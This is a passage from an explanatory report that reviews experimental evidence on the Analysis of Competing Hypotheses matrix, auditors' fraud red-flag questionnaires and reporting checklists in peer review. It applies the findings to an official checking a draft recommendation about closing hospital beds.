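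ACH may therefore help beginners, but that finding comes from only seven beginners who used ACH and five who didn't. The statistical test also treated nine results from each person as separate observations, which makes the finding look more certain than it is.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

In a trial, Mandel and colleagues gave 50 British intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, a problem with a known answer. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 characteristics (such as speaking a certain language) were in each tribe, and which of those characteristics the man had. Bayes' rule, treating the characteristics as independent, gives a 46% probability for one tribe and 31%, 15% and 8% for the others.

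The researchers randomly assigned 25 of the analysts to learn ACH in a half-day session and use it on the task. The other 25 worked however they liked and received the training afterwards. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examines what the same 50 analysts wrote down while working, so the two papers describe one experiment, although reviewers can easily count them as two.

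| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 clues as relevant | 92% | 68% |
| Considered how informative the clues were | 80% | 32% |
| Tested how much the conclusion depended on assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Average error in the four probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Average total of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |

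With ACH, the analysts used more of the clues and were much better at judging which were useful. But they were no better at choosing the right tribe, and few of them used the starting probabilities, which the method doesn't include. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals were far off in both groups.

The difference in average error could be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 percentage points better with ACH to 11 points worse, so the trial doesn't show that ACH does harm, though it makes a large improvement on this task unlikely.

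Among the analysts who worked without ACH, those who judged the clues' usefulness better also gave more accurate probabilities. This link was almost absent in the ACH group. Mandel and colleagues hadn't expected this and want someone to repeat the test. They suggest that working through the matrix row by row helps people evaluate each clue, but that the scoring rule combines the clues badly.

### Later experiments

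Whitesmith (2019) used a scenario based on real intelligence about Iraqi weapons to test the version of ACH that Britain's Cabinet Office taught to intelligence staff. Karvetski and Mandel report that in this test, ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people read the evidence.

Karvetski and Mandel wanted a task closer to an analyst's daily work. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and gave each of them six graffiti cases, in which they had to judge whether the suspect was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence in each case was a background check with a verdict such as "likely", and claims from two informants with NATO reliability codes. Participants randomly assigned to the ACH group worked through an on-screen version of the matrix.

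These cases had no right answer, so the experiment tested whether people's judgements were consistent. Each case had a mirror image, in which the same evidence pointed the other way. Someone who gave a 70% probability of a gang member in one case should have given 70% for a street artist in the other. On average, people who used ACH were off by 22 percentage points and the others by 18, a small difference on the edge of statistical significance. ACH users were no better at giving probabilities that added up to 100%, or at matching what Bayes' rule implied from their own estimates of the informants' reliability. They also gave weight to claims they themselves considered no better than a coin toss, which moved their ratings about 30% as far as completely reliable ones did.

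*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) examines how the layout of evidence affects the bias that ACH is supposed to correct. In the study, 161 students and staff at a British university saw the same evidence in one of three layouts. Most of those who saw the usual ACH matrix or plain text chose the hypothesis with the most support, regardless of the evidence against it, while most of those who saw the hypotheses in rows and the evidence in columns did not. Swapping the rows and columns takes no extra work, but the result needs repeating with more than two hypotheses.

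In the paper's second study, 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets completed four such tasks without ACH instructions. About 66% chose in a way that suggested they weighed evidence on both sides. Another 19% seemed to count only support, and 15% seemed to count only contradictions, which is what ACH prescribes. Those who weighed both sides were the most likely to change their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed. These results suggest the bias is less common among analysts than Heuer feared. But the tasks came with the ratings already filled in, and the participants had no favourite theory to protect, so an analyst who has defended a conclusion for a year may behave differently.

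### The case for the techniques

Defenders of ACH can argue that it is meant to make reasoning visible, so that colleagues can see exactly where they disagree. But the matrix shows an analyst's reasoning only if the conclusion came from it. In the trial with 50 analysts, nine of the 25 who used ACH reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. Only five ranked the tribes by inconsistent evidence alone, as their training required, and most added up evidence on both sides. That may have been wiser, but someone auditing their matrices by the official rules would misunderstand how they had reached their answers.

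There is less evidence on shared argument. Dhami and colleagues describe an experiment in which nine groups of three students used a collaborative version of ACH, and confirmation bias persisted in all nine groups. Every group used ACH, so the experiment can't show whether the method reduced or increased the bias. *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* describes a large study of professional analysts who wrote reports together on an online platform, using a different technique called Contending Analyses. Its main comparison is with the analysts' usual tools and methods, so it tests the combined effect of the platform, the group work and the technique.

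The tasks were artificial. Real analysts rarely know exactly how common a characteristic is, and nobody gives them a complete list of explanations. Mandel and colleagues reply that a method which doesn't help with a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. This is only partly convincing, because ACH is said to make people think of explanations they would have missed, and a task that names all four tribes can't test that. ACH is also said to help people keep track of a large amount of evidence, but the closest test of this, with 60 pieces of evidence, involved only 24 people.

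Training was also short, ranging from half a day for the British analysts to a few screens for the Canadian graduates. Better-trained analysts might well have picked the right tribe more often, but even careful use of the technique could not have given them good probabilities. For example, an analyst might rate a clue −1 if fewer than half of a tribe's members would match the man, and −2 if only 10% would. Adding up the negative ratings produces a three-way tie between the right tribe and the two least likely ones. Also dropping the two clues that count against every tribe puts the right tribe first, but it leaves the other three tied, although one of them is nearly four times as likely as another.

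More training can't fix the scoring rule, and it may be hard to get people to follow the rule. In a trial with 191 law students (Dhami et al., 2024), only about a third of those trained in ACH reported using the matrix. The ACH-trained group did no better at looking for evidence that might clear a suspect than students who had only read about cognitive bias.

A looser structure may work better. Stromer-Galley et al. (2021), in *Flexible versus structured support for reasoning*, compared unaided reasoning in a web application with two techniques, one with a fixed order of steps and a more flexible one called TRACE. The flexible technique produced better reasoning than the other two. This suggests that some of the trouble with ACH comes from its fixed procedure, and that other kinds of structure deserve testing. It isn't evidence of greater accuracy, because good reasoning can still lead to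 a wrong conclusion.

Most of the unfavourable experiments come from an overlapping group of researchers, including Mandel, Dhami and Karvetski. But Whitesmith's research and the research with the law students also found no benefit. So far there is no good evidence that ACH makes experienced analysts more accurate.

### Correcting and averaging the judgements

In the tribes experiment, two simple calculations improved the analysts' probabilities after they had finished. The first made the smallest changes needed for each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%. For example, if an analyst gave 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which total 120%, it would subtract 5 points from each. This correction reduced the average error across all 50 analysts from 23 percentage points to 15.

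The second calculation averaged the corrected probabilities of all 50 analysts. This reduced the error to 9 points, 61% below where it started. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three analysts, and adding more made little difference. Mandel and colleagues also tried giving more weight to analysts whose original probabilities were more consistent, but this worked no better than a plain average.

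The gains are less impressive than they sound, because the starting point was so poor. Someone who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have had an average error of 13.5 points, which is lower than that of the corrected individual judgements. Averaging also reduced the error of randomly generated numbers by a similar amount, since it pulls extreme guesses towards the middle. But averaging the analysts' judgements also made their ranking of the tribes more accurate, which didn't happen with the random numbers, showing that the analysts did know something about the answer. The result comes from one problem with one set of right answers, although earlier research also found that two to five judges provide most of the benefit.

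The deputy director could try this with the clinics by asking three analysts how likely each of the three explanations is, scaling each person's answers to add up to 100%, and averaging them. It might take each analyst half an hour. They should answer before they see the draft's conclusion or talk to each other, because averaging cancels out individual mistakes but not shared ones. If the clinics average 35% and the draft treats them as the established cause, she has a good reason to send it back. She won't be able to tell from the numbers which sentence or source is wrong.

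### What a completed matrix tells an approver

A matrix attached to a draft shows which explanations the author claims to have considered and which evidence is supposed to distinguish them. That makes some errors easier to find. The deputy director can look for a missing explanation, two rows that rely on the same source, or a rating that makes no sense. She can also check whether the conclusion follows from the ratings and ask how often each explanation has been right in the past, since the matrix probably leaves that out.

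The reviewer can't read a probability from the scores. A score of −1 against −2 doesn't mean that one explanation is twice as likely as the other, or even that it is more likely. She also can't tell whether the author used the matrix to reach the conclusion or filled it in afterwards to justify it. An AI system can produce a neat matrix for any conclusion, just as it can produce a paragraph headed "Alternatives".

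With ninety minutes for the whole document, she would do best to find the row that determines the ranking and open its source. In the clinics example, that row is the survey. If the clinics surveyed only their own patients, the main evidence against a change in recording is gone, and she should call the hospitals before anyone closes any beds.

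## Looking for signs of deception: fraud questionnaires in auditing

An analyst who fills in a matrix is usually trying to get the right answer, but a company's managers may have falsified its accounts and be hiding the evidence. Auditors therefore look for red flags, circumstances that seem to be more common where accounts are fraudulent. Audit firms often list these in a questionnaire.

### From warning signs to boxes

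The US audit regulator's standard on fraud, the PCAOB's *AS 2401*, requires auditors to obtain "reasonable assurance", which is not a guarantee, that accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning one large enough to matter to people who rely on them. The IAASB, which writes international auditing standards, puts the main responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud on the company's own managers and directors in its *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025), though they may be the people committing it. In *Detecting Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, Bourke and Van Peursem (2004) cite an analysis of US fraud cases from 1987 to 1997, in which regulators linked the chief executive, the finance chief or both to the fraud in 83% of them.

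Auditing standards group red flags under three conditions: a pressure or incentive to commit fraud, an opportunity, and an attitude that lets people justify it to themselves. Lou and Wang (2009), in *Fraud Risk Factor Of The Fraud Triangle*, trace this "fraud triangle" to Cressey's interviews with convicted embezzlers, published in 1953.

A fraud questionnaire lists the red flags, and the auditor ticks yes or no for each. Wood adapted one from a US standard in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*. Its 19 items include "High dependence on debt" and "Management controlled by a single person or small group". After completing the questionnaire, the auditor judges the overall risk of fraud, and that judgement is supposed to guide which tests the team carries out.

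A red flag is only a possible sign of fraud, unlike retracted flaps before take-off, which are themselves an error. Many honest companies are deep in debt, so the auditor has to decide what each "yes" means. Experience is little help because, as Bourke and Van Peursem note, most auditors have never knowingly encountered fraud by management.

### Lower ratings for fraudulent companies

Pincus (1989) had auditors assess a case with fraud and a case without, and gave only some of them a red-flag questionnaire. According to Wood, the questionnaire made no significant difference to ratings of the honest company. Auditors who used it rated the risk at the fraudulent company lower than those who didn't. If both results hold, the questionnaire made auditors worse at telling the two companies apart.

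Hayes (2006) reports in *An Examination of the Factors That Influence an Auditor's Decision* that the questionnaire users nevertheless gathered information more uniformly and completely. A supervisor inspecting the files would probably have preferred their work. Hayes adds that such documentation may help a firm defend itself in a lawsuit.

Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors a real case in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission had taken action over fraud, and asked them to rate the risk and design the audit tests. Auditors who had a standard risk checklist again rated the risk lower than those who had none. The experiment didn't include an honest company, so it can't show whether the checklist made auditors worse at telling fraudulent companies from honest ones or less suspicious of all companies.

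Asare and Wright also gave some of the auditors a standard audit programme, a ready-made list of tests. These auditors designed less effective tests for fraud than those who started without one, measured against a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated. They were also no more willing to consult fraud specialists, who might have made up for the weaker tests.

The third finding was that auditors who rated the risk of fraud higher did not plan more effective tests, though they were more inclined to consult a specialist. A high rating was therefore a useful safeguard mainly where someone with more expertise was available to take over.

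Extra effort can also be poorly targeted. In a 1997 experiment by Zimbelman, which Hayes describes, auditors who had to assess fraud risk separately from other risks spent longer reading the red flags. They also budgeted more hours for the audit, but did so in both the fraudulent and the honest case.

### A checklist, a model and a conversation

Eining et al. (1997), in *Reliance on Decision Aids*, compared different kinds of help. Their 93 auditors assessed cases with varying levels of fraud risk, in one of four conditions:

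| Help provided | What it did with the red flags |
|---|---|
| None | Left everything to the auditor |
| Checklist | Listed them, with no rule for combining the answers |
| Statistical model | Combined the answers into a suggested assessment |
| Expert system | Also led the auditor through the assessment in a dialogue |

The statistical model was a logit model, which gives each warning sign a weight and turns the weighted answers into a probability of fraud. Auditors who used it distinguished levels of risk better than those who had the checklist or no aid, and the checklist users did no better than the unaided auditors. Those who used the expert system did best and were also more consistent in choosing what to do next.

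Eining et al. designed the dialogue to make auditors more willing to rely on the system, and they credit the system's success to the dialogue. For a paper form, the comparison between the checklist and the model matters most, because it suggests that auditors need help combining the answers as well as collecting them.

### How harmless answers hide a telling one

Pincus suspected that the auditors who used the questionnaire had considered fewer relevant facts than the unaided auditors, even though they had gathered information more completely. Both could be true if they collected everything on the list but overlooked what it left out. A list with poor coverage would make this worse.

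She also suggested that unaided auditors had focused on the bad signs, while the questionnaire led its users to balance good, neutral and bad ones. This could cause dilution, in which facts irrelevant to fraud weaken the effect of relevant ones.

Suppose 40 of every 1,000 companies falsify their accounts, and auditors check for fraud with a ten-item questionnaire. One item asks whether managers have lied to the auditors, which is true of 60% of fraudulent companies and 5% of honest ones. Three ask about pressures such as heavy debt, each of which affects 30% of fraudulent companies and 20% of honest ones. The other six have nothing to do with fraud.

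| Invented answers | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Managers lied to the auditors | Yes | No |
| Three common pressures | No to all | Yes to all |
| Six unrelated items | No to all | No to all |
| Number of "yes" answers | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Probability of fraud | 25% | 6% |

At company A, the lie alone raises the probability of fraud from 4% to 33%, because 24 of the 40 fraudulent companies lie and so do 48 of the 960 honest ones. The absence of the three pressures should lower it to 25%, assuming that the items are independent of each other, and the six unrelated answers should not change it. But an auditor who sees nine harmless answers next to one bad one may lower the estimate much further. Counting the "yes" answers is no better, because it makes company B look three times as risky as company A.

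Wood tested dilution on 140 auditors with an average of about three years' experience. They assessed a fictional publisher of college textbooks in either a high-risk version (for instance, the chief executive's relatives filled the board) or a low-risk one. For half of the groups, Wood added six facts that experienced auditors had judged irrelevant, such as that the company had cancelled one of its 11 holidays. The auditors rated the risk of fraud from 0 to 9.

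| Average rating | Relevant facts only | Irrelevant facts added |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, with questionnaire | 7.00 | 6.50 |
| High risk, without | 6.07 | 6.60 |
| Low risk, with questionnaire | 5.58 | 4.82 |
| Low risk, without | 5.61 | 5.37 |

Averaged over both versions, the irrelevant facts lowered questionnaire users' ratings by 0.63 points and raised the other auditors' ratings by 0.15. Wood's explanation is that the questionnaire gives auditors a picture of a typical fraudulent company, and they then count anything that doesn't match it as reassuring, including irrelevant facts such as a cancelled holiday.

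The evidence does not fully support Wood's conclusion that the questionnaire impaired judgement. Wood tested for an effect in only one direction, which gave a P value of 0.04 for the difference in dilution. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.08. With the irrelevant facts included, questionnaire users also rated the high-risk company about the same as everyone else did, losing the advantage they had when they saw only relevant facts.

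In the same figures, the gap between the high-risk and low-risk ratings averaged 1.55 points among people who used the questionnaire and 0.85 among those who did not, so if anything the users told the two versions apart better. That difference could easily be chance, but the evidence for it is nearly as strong as the evidence for the dilution.

Auditors using the forms had to decide for themselves how much weight to give each warning sign. *Measurement and Combination of Red Flags* points out that professional guidance listed warning signs for years without explaining how to measure or combine them. Researchers mostly recorded each sign as present or absent, although a company's debt, for example, can range from slightly high to ruinous.

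### Is the design to blame?

In *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing*, Boritz and Timoshenko (2014) defend the checklist. They argue that some of the criticism applies to generic lists that auditors use alone, combining the answers by their own judgement. They recommend tailoring the list to the client and the task, and using a formal model to combine the answers.

The experiments partly support this. Eining et al. found that a model helped where a plain checklist didn't. Working in a group may also help. In *The impact of groups and decision aid reliance on fraud risk assessment*, Alon and Dwyer (2010) found that groups with a list of fraud risk factors made better decisions, even though they relied on the list less.

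How a form divides up the judgement also matters. Lou and Wang describe an experiment by Wilks and Zimbelman in which some auditors rated managers' attitude, opportunity and incentive separately, while others gave only an overall rating. When the managers seemed trustworthy, the auditors who gave separate ratings were less swayed by that impression and responded more to signs of opportunity and incentive.

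Tailoring the list is sensible but has less evidence behind it. Wood deliberately included red flags that didn't apply to the publisher, as a standard form would, but none of these experiments compared a tailored list with a generic one. A better list also doesn't solve the problem Asare and Wright found at the next stage, where auditors who saw more risk failed to plan better tests.

Critics of surgical checklist studies blamed poor implementation without always measuring it. Boritz and Timoshenko have a stronger case, because Eining et al. tested an aid with a rule for combining answers and it worked better. But their defence doesn't apply to an organisation whose staff still fill in a generic form and weigh the answers in their heads.

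### Models that people don't follow

Bell and Carcello (2000) built a logit model from factors including rapid growth, weak controls and managers who had lied to the auditors. According to Bourke and Van Peursem, the model assessed fraud risk significantly more accurately than practising auditors did.

But accuracy figures for such models can mislead. Lou and Wang built one that correctly classified 86.5% of the 564 Taiwanese companies in their sample. Since 467 of those companies had no known fraud, calling every company honest would have scored 83% without catching any fraud. Outside the sample, where fraud is rarer, a larger share of the model's alarms would be false. Bourke and Van Peursem report that false alarms are a well-known weakness of these models, and that auditors respond by disregarding them and leaving their planned tests unchanged.

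Hayes's review gives other reasons why a good model or checklist may have little effect. Davis (1998) asked 206 auditors to judge whether a company could stay in business. They appeared to ignore a statistical model but gave some weight to a checklist with a combining rule that they could easily verify. But Boatsman and colleagues (1997) found that auditors deliberately moved away from a computerised checklist's recommendation when they faced penalties for a wrong decision.

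Making people use a rule can lead them to game it. Kachelmeier and Messier (1990) gave auditors a formula for deciding how many items of stock to check. The results suggested that the auditors chose the number they wanted and "worked backwards" to inputs that would produce it. An approver who has already decided to sign could likewise choose answers on a scored form that produce a passing score.

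Wood suggests having a less experienced auditor record the answers, and having a manager judge the risk or a formula calculate it. This makes it harder to work backwards from a desired score, provided the person recording the answers doesn't know which score the manager hopes to see. Hayes also cites research in which people relied more on an aid they had helped to develop.

### From a rating to a test

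An auditor can't tell from a high risk rating where to look. Simon, in *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations on Auditors' Identification*, tried to fix this by prompting some auditors to connect the red flags with the managers' goals. Suppose a company lets risky customers buy more on credit but sets aside no extra money for unpaid bills. If its managers are anxious to report another year of rising profits, they may be counting sales that customers will never pay for. The auditor can then test whether those customers are paying.

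The prompted auditors named more of the ways fraud was likely to be happening, but their lists weren't longer overall, so a larger share of their suspicions was relevant. Auditors who named more relevant risks also chose more relevant tests, though better auditors might do both without a prompt. Asking auditors to write down their expected results beforehand added no benefit.

The latest international standard on fraud also emphasises how auditors respond to the risks they find. It applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026 and calls for responses that directly address the fraud risks identified, according to Crowe's *Fraud Risk in the Financial Statement Audit*. ICAP's *Overview of Key Revisions to ISA 240 and ISA 570* describes an added "stand-back" step, in which auditors must reassess the fraud risks and decide whether they have enough evidence before finishing.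 It is too early to know whether this will improve detection.

Recent evidence about practice is thin. An unsigned article, Ciferi's *ISA 240 Revised 2024*, reports that Dutch inspectors in 2025 found deficient responses to fraud risk in 17 of 20 audit files at one group of firms and 6 of 12 at another. Inspectors may pick files that look troublesome, so these proportions may not hold for all audits. Kassem, in *Beyond the Numbers*, interviewed 26 experienced auditors about assessing managers' motives. Such interviews can suggest better items for a checklist, but they can't show whether using it uncovers more fraud.

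The deputy director's form needs a rule for weighing the answers and an action that follows from them. Suppose eleven of its twelve answers are reassuring, but the twelfth shows that the estimate of hospital savings has no source. Counting the answers would make the draft look sound, even though the case for closing beds depends on that estimate. Her office could decide in advance to stop any draft whose main recommendation depends on an unsourced figure, whatever the other answers are.

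To choose such rules, the office has to look at sound drafts as well as faulty ones. If 30 of 40 faulty drafts and 300 of 400 sound drafts contained an unsourced figure, the rate would be 75% in both groups. An unsourced figure might still need correcting, but it wouldn't help her decide which drafts deserve more of her ninety minutes.

For each warning sign, the form should ask which claim is in doubt and what would settle it. An analyst can act on "get the savings spreadsheet from the finance team and recalculate the total" but not on "high risk".

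## Checking a document for missing content: reporting checklists in peer review

Journals ask peer reviewers, usually researchers in the same field, to read a paper and advise the editor on whether to publish it. Like the deputy director, they didn't write the text and can't redo the work behind it. They can easily miss what the paper leaves out.

Researchers and editors have drawn up reporting guidelines, which list the information that an article of a given kind must contain. CONSORT covers randomised trials, SPIRIT covers the plans (protocols) for such trials, and ARRIVE covers experiments on animals. Under one CONSORT item, the article must describe how the researchers kept the doctors who enrolled patients from knowing which treatment the next patient would get. A doctor who knew could steer healthier patients towards the new drug. If the paper doesn't mention any precaution, readers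 can't tell whether this could have happened.

Such omissions are common. *Impact of a short version of the CONSORT checklist for peer reviewers* (Speich, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of 1,122 trial reports in which half did not explain this precaution and 31% did not define the main outcome. More than 600 journals endorse CONSORT, but endorsement may mean only a sentence in the instructions to authors. In a 2014 survey of 168 journals, 106 mentioned CONSORT in those instructions, and only 38 of the 106 required authors to submit a completed checklist.

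A journal can also ask reviewers to use the checklist, or have an editor or a specialist check the paper against it. *Are Peer Reviewers Encouraged to Use Reporting Guidelines?* (2012) found that 46% of 41 sets of reviewer instructions mentioned reporting guidelines.

### Ten items by email

The easiest way to involve reviewers is to send them a reminder. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two randomised trials of this approach, one on trial reports at seven medical journals and the other on trial protocols at *BMJ Open*.

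Once a reviewer had agreed to review a manuscript, the researchers randomly assigned the manuscript to usual review or to reminders. In the reminder group, the editorial office also emailed each reviewer a list of ten important items that papers often report poorly, with a brief explanation of each, and asked them to check for these items and request any that were missing. Neither reviewers nor authors knew about the study. Assessors who didn't know which group an article was in then counted how many of the ten items the published version reported adequately.

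| | Published articles | With reminder | Usual review | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial reports | 243 | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.7 points (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| Trial protocols | 178 | 46.1% | 45.6% | 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3) |

Both intervals include zero, and both rule out an improvement as large as the rise from 56% to 70% that the researchers had hoped for in trial reports. A gain of five points would still fit the data, and might be worth sending an email for. An item with several parts counted as adequate only if every part was there, but counting the parts separately made little difference.

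The protocols, at least, still had plenty of room for improvement. Late delivery doesn't explain the result either, since only one manuscript had all its reviews in before the email could be sent. But the researchers couldn't include the list in the journals' standard instructions, and some reviewers may have overlooked a separate email.

### A checklist or a statistician

*Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) compared a reporting checklist with a statistical reviewer at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal. Every paper went to two clinical reviewers. The researchers randomly decided whether a statistician would also review it, and whether the clinicians would receive the checklist with a letter suggesting they use it. Some papers got both and some got neither.

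Two assessors, who didn't know which interventions each paper had received, rated 36 aspects of each paper from 1 to 5, before and after review. Across 115 papers, adding a statistician raised the total by 5.5 points and suggesting a checklist raised it by 0.9. The published 95% confidence intervals are 4.3 to 6.7 for the statistician and −0.3 to 2.1 for the checklist, but these look too narrow. Given the standard deviation of 6.4 points that Cobo and colleagues report, they should be about 3 to 8 and about −1.4 to 3.2. The wider interval for the statistician still excludes zero, but the benefit is modest, equal to a one-point improvement on five or six of the 36 aspects.

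The trial can't fully separate the statistician's skill from the effect of a third reader, because no group received an extra clinician. The largest improvements were in areas such as quantitative methods and study design, which suggests that the statistician's skill mattered. But style and organisation also improved, and any careful reader might have helped with those. The checklist result is also hard to interpret, since nobody asked the clinicians whether they had used it.

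A 2011 trial at the same journal combined the two approaches. In *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review*, Cobo, Cortés and colleagues randomly assigned 92 papers to usual review, or to usual review plus an additional review by Cobo, a senior statistician. Cobo went through the relevant guideline and asked the authors for anything missing. This took a little over an hour and produced 13 or 14 requests per paper. Overall quality, on a five-point scale, improved by 0.25 points more with the additional review, but the confidence interval ran from 0.05 points worse to 0.54 better. Ratings rose for 43% of the papers with the additional review and 20% of the others. Speich and colleagues describe the improvement as strong, whereas Cobo and colleagues called it "not definitively demonstrated".

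*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) pooled this trial with the checklist part of the 2007 trial and estimated that checklists improved papers by 0.19 standard deviations (interval −0.22 to 0.61). That average is hard to use because it combines the effect of a list that clinicians were free to ignore with the effect of an hour of a statistician's time. The estimate for adding a statistician was 0.58 (interval 0.19 to 0.98), but it comes from 105 papers at a single journal.

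*Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) reports a small trial at *BMJ Open* that gave a clearer result for specialists. A doctoral student with expertise in CONSORT checked eight core items in each paper and wrote specific requests, with examples of good wording, which the editor sent to the authors with the ordinary reviews. A typical request was to state exactly who didn't know which treatment patients were getting, instead of just calling the trial "double-blind".

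Papers with this check ended up with 7.0 of the eight items adequately reported, compared with 5.7 under usual review. After adjustment for initial quality, the difference was 1.43 items (interval 0.31 to 2.58). The check took an average of 87 minutes per paper. The trial included only 24 papers, and editors rejected six before revision. The researchers had to score those six with a formula that counted rejecting a poor paper as a success. Cobo also worked on this trial and rated its papers, so another team should repeat it.

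### Asking authors to fill in the form

Many journals have authors fill in the checklist themselves. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 1,689 animal research papers at *PLOS ONE* to usual handling or to a request for a completed ARRIVE checklist. Authors in the checklist group had to give the page on which each item appeared, but nobody checked their answers against the paper.

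None of the 672 accepted papers met all 38 of the guideline's requirements. The median paper met 39.5% of them in the checklist group and 36.8% in the other group. The only significant improvement was in the share of papers that adequately described the animals' living conditions, such as food and lighting, which rose from 52% to 74%. The checklist group's papers spent a median of nine days in the editorial office, compared with six for the others.

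Authors had nevertheless returned the form for 301 of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group, so recorded compliance was about 91%. Blanco and colleagues found a similar gap. The 24 papers they studied all arrived with a completed CONSORT checklist, but before review they adequately reported fewer than five of the eight core items on average. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* (2023) found that 18 of 250 animal studies from 2018 claimed to follow ARRIVE, and none came close to full compliance.

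The *PLOS ONE* result suggests that asking for page numbers on the deputy director's form will do little unless somebody looks them up.

Authors may find it easier to include information in a first draft than to add it to a finished paper. Barnes, Boutron and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of an online writing aid tool*, tested the writing tool COBWEB on 41 master's and doctoral students. Each student had four hours to write six parts of a methods section from a real trial's protocol. For three randomly chosen parts, the tool listed the points to include and gave an example. Completeness averaged 7.1 out of 10 with the tool and 5.0 without it, and the interval for the difference ran from 1.5 to 2.7. However, the exercise was supervised, and the study compared the tool only with no guidance.

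Trials on real papers have been less encouraging. Hopewell and colleagues gave authors a customised checklist when they revised their papers, and found no overall improvement (*Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, 2016). Struthers, Harwood and colleagues tested templates with the guideline's items built in, for use throughout the writing. They found no reliable evidence that the templates made papers more complete than simply telling authors which guideline to use (*There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, 2025).

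### From noticing to correcting

A reminder to a reviewer improves the published paper only if the reviewer notices an omission and mentions it, and the author then supplies the information, at the editor's insistence if necessary. Speich and colleagues measured only the published articles, so they couldn't tell which of these steps failed. They suggest that unpaid reviewers may be too busy for another task, or may know the guidelines no better than authors do. Authors may also have ignored the reviewers' comments.

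Better reviewing can have little effect on published papers, because reviewers mention only some omissions and authors fix only some of those. Suppose 40% of the required items are missing from submitted papers, reviewers mention a fifth of these, and authors fix half of what reviewers mention. The published papers will contain 64% of the items. If an email reminder doubles the number of omissions that reviewers mention, this rises only to 68%. The results for trial reports are consistent with a four-point difference, so they don't prove that reviewers ignored the email.

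In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) studied only whether reviewers notice missing content. They recruited 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed a trial report and trained them online. Each participant checked one paper with COBPeer, a tool that breaks eight CONSORT topics into yes-or-no questions. The team compared their answers with what the journals' own reviewers had written about the same papers. Pairs of experienced assessors determined which topics were incompletely reported.

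| | Novices with the tool | Journal reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete topics flagged | 86% | 20% |
| Complete topics flagged | 39% | 23% |
| d′ | about 1.3 | about −0.1 |

The journal reviewers complained about complete topics as often as incomplete ones. The comparison with the novices puts them at a disadvantage, because nobody had asked them to judge each topic, and they had the rest of the paper to assess. The novices had only that task and knew they were in a study. The study also wasn't a randomised trial, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the tool, the training or the narrow task.

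The novices were good at checking whether the paper gave its registration number, flagging 89% of the incomplete cases and only 5% of the complete ones. On side effects, they flagged 97% of the incomplete cases but also 92% of the complete ones. The tool counted a topic as incomplete if a single detail was missing, while the experienced assessors objected only to gaps that would seriously hamper someone using the results.

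An office may therefore not need a senior specialist to find omissions, though deciding which omissions matter probably takes more skill. Most of the novices were physicians, and two-thirds had some training in appraising trials, but a short course and specific questions seem to have helped them a lot.

Authors don't always fix the omissions that reviewers point out. In the 2011 trial, assessors rated how closely authors followed each suggestion, from 1 to 5. Where papers received both kinds of review, the average was 3.08 for suggestions from ordinary reviewers and 2.70 for those based on guidelines. Cobo and colleagues suggest that some requests came too late, since researchers who never calculated how many patients they needed can't describe the calculation. Bruce and colleagues add that editors may not enforce the changes reviewers ask for, though none of these trials measured the editor's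 effect separately.

Unlike a peer reviewer, the deputy director can refuse to sign until the analyst fills the gaps. She doesn't have to find them herself. A trained colleague could spend half an hour on eight questions, such as "Does the draft state which year's prices the savings are in?", and send the analyst a specific request for each missing answer.

### Complete but wrong

A paper that describes how a computer assigned patients to treatments satisfies CONSORT even if the description is false. The rating scale used in both *Medicina Clínica* trials also assesses the report, not the research behind it. Finding false statements is a separate task, which researchers test by planting errors in manuscripts.

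One COBPeer question goes beyond completeness by asking the reviewer to compare the main outcome in the paper with the one in the trial's public registration, because researchers sometimes switch to an outcome that makes their results look better. The novices caught 61% of the 36 switches and the journal reviewers 11%, with false-alarm rates of about 23% and 2%. The groups differed less in their ability to tell switched outcomes from unswitched ones (d′ of about 1.0 for the novices and 0.8 for the journal reviewers), so much of the novices' higher catch rate came from flagging more readily.

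Giving reviewers the registered outcome may not be enough to correct the paper. Speich and colleagues cite a 2022 trial by Jones and colleagues in which reviewers received this information, but the published papers matched their registrations no better than before.

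## Arranging an argument against the draft

A draft can satisfy a reporting checklist and have every figure correct, but still recommend the wrong thing. For example, emergency admissions may really have fallen by 12%, but closing beds could still be a mistake if the remaining patients tend to arrive in the same few winter weeks. Someone has to argue against the recommendation to expose that kind of mistake, and many people would rather not do that to a colleague or a boss, so a structured challenge assigns someone to do it.

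### Attack, rival plan, imagined failure

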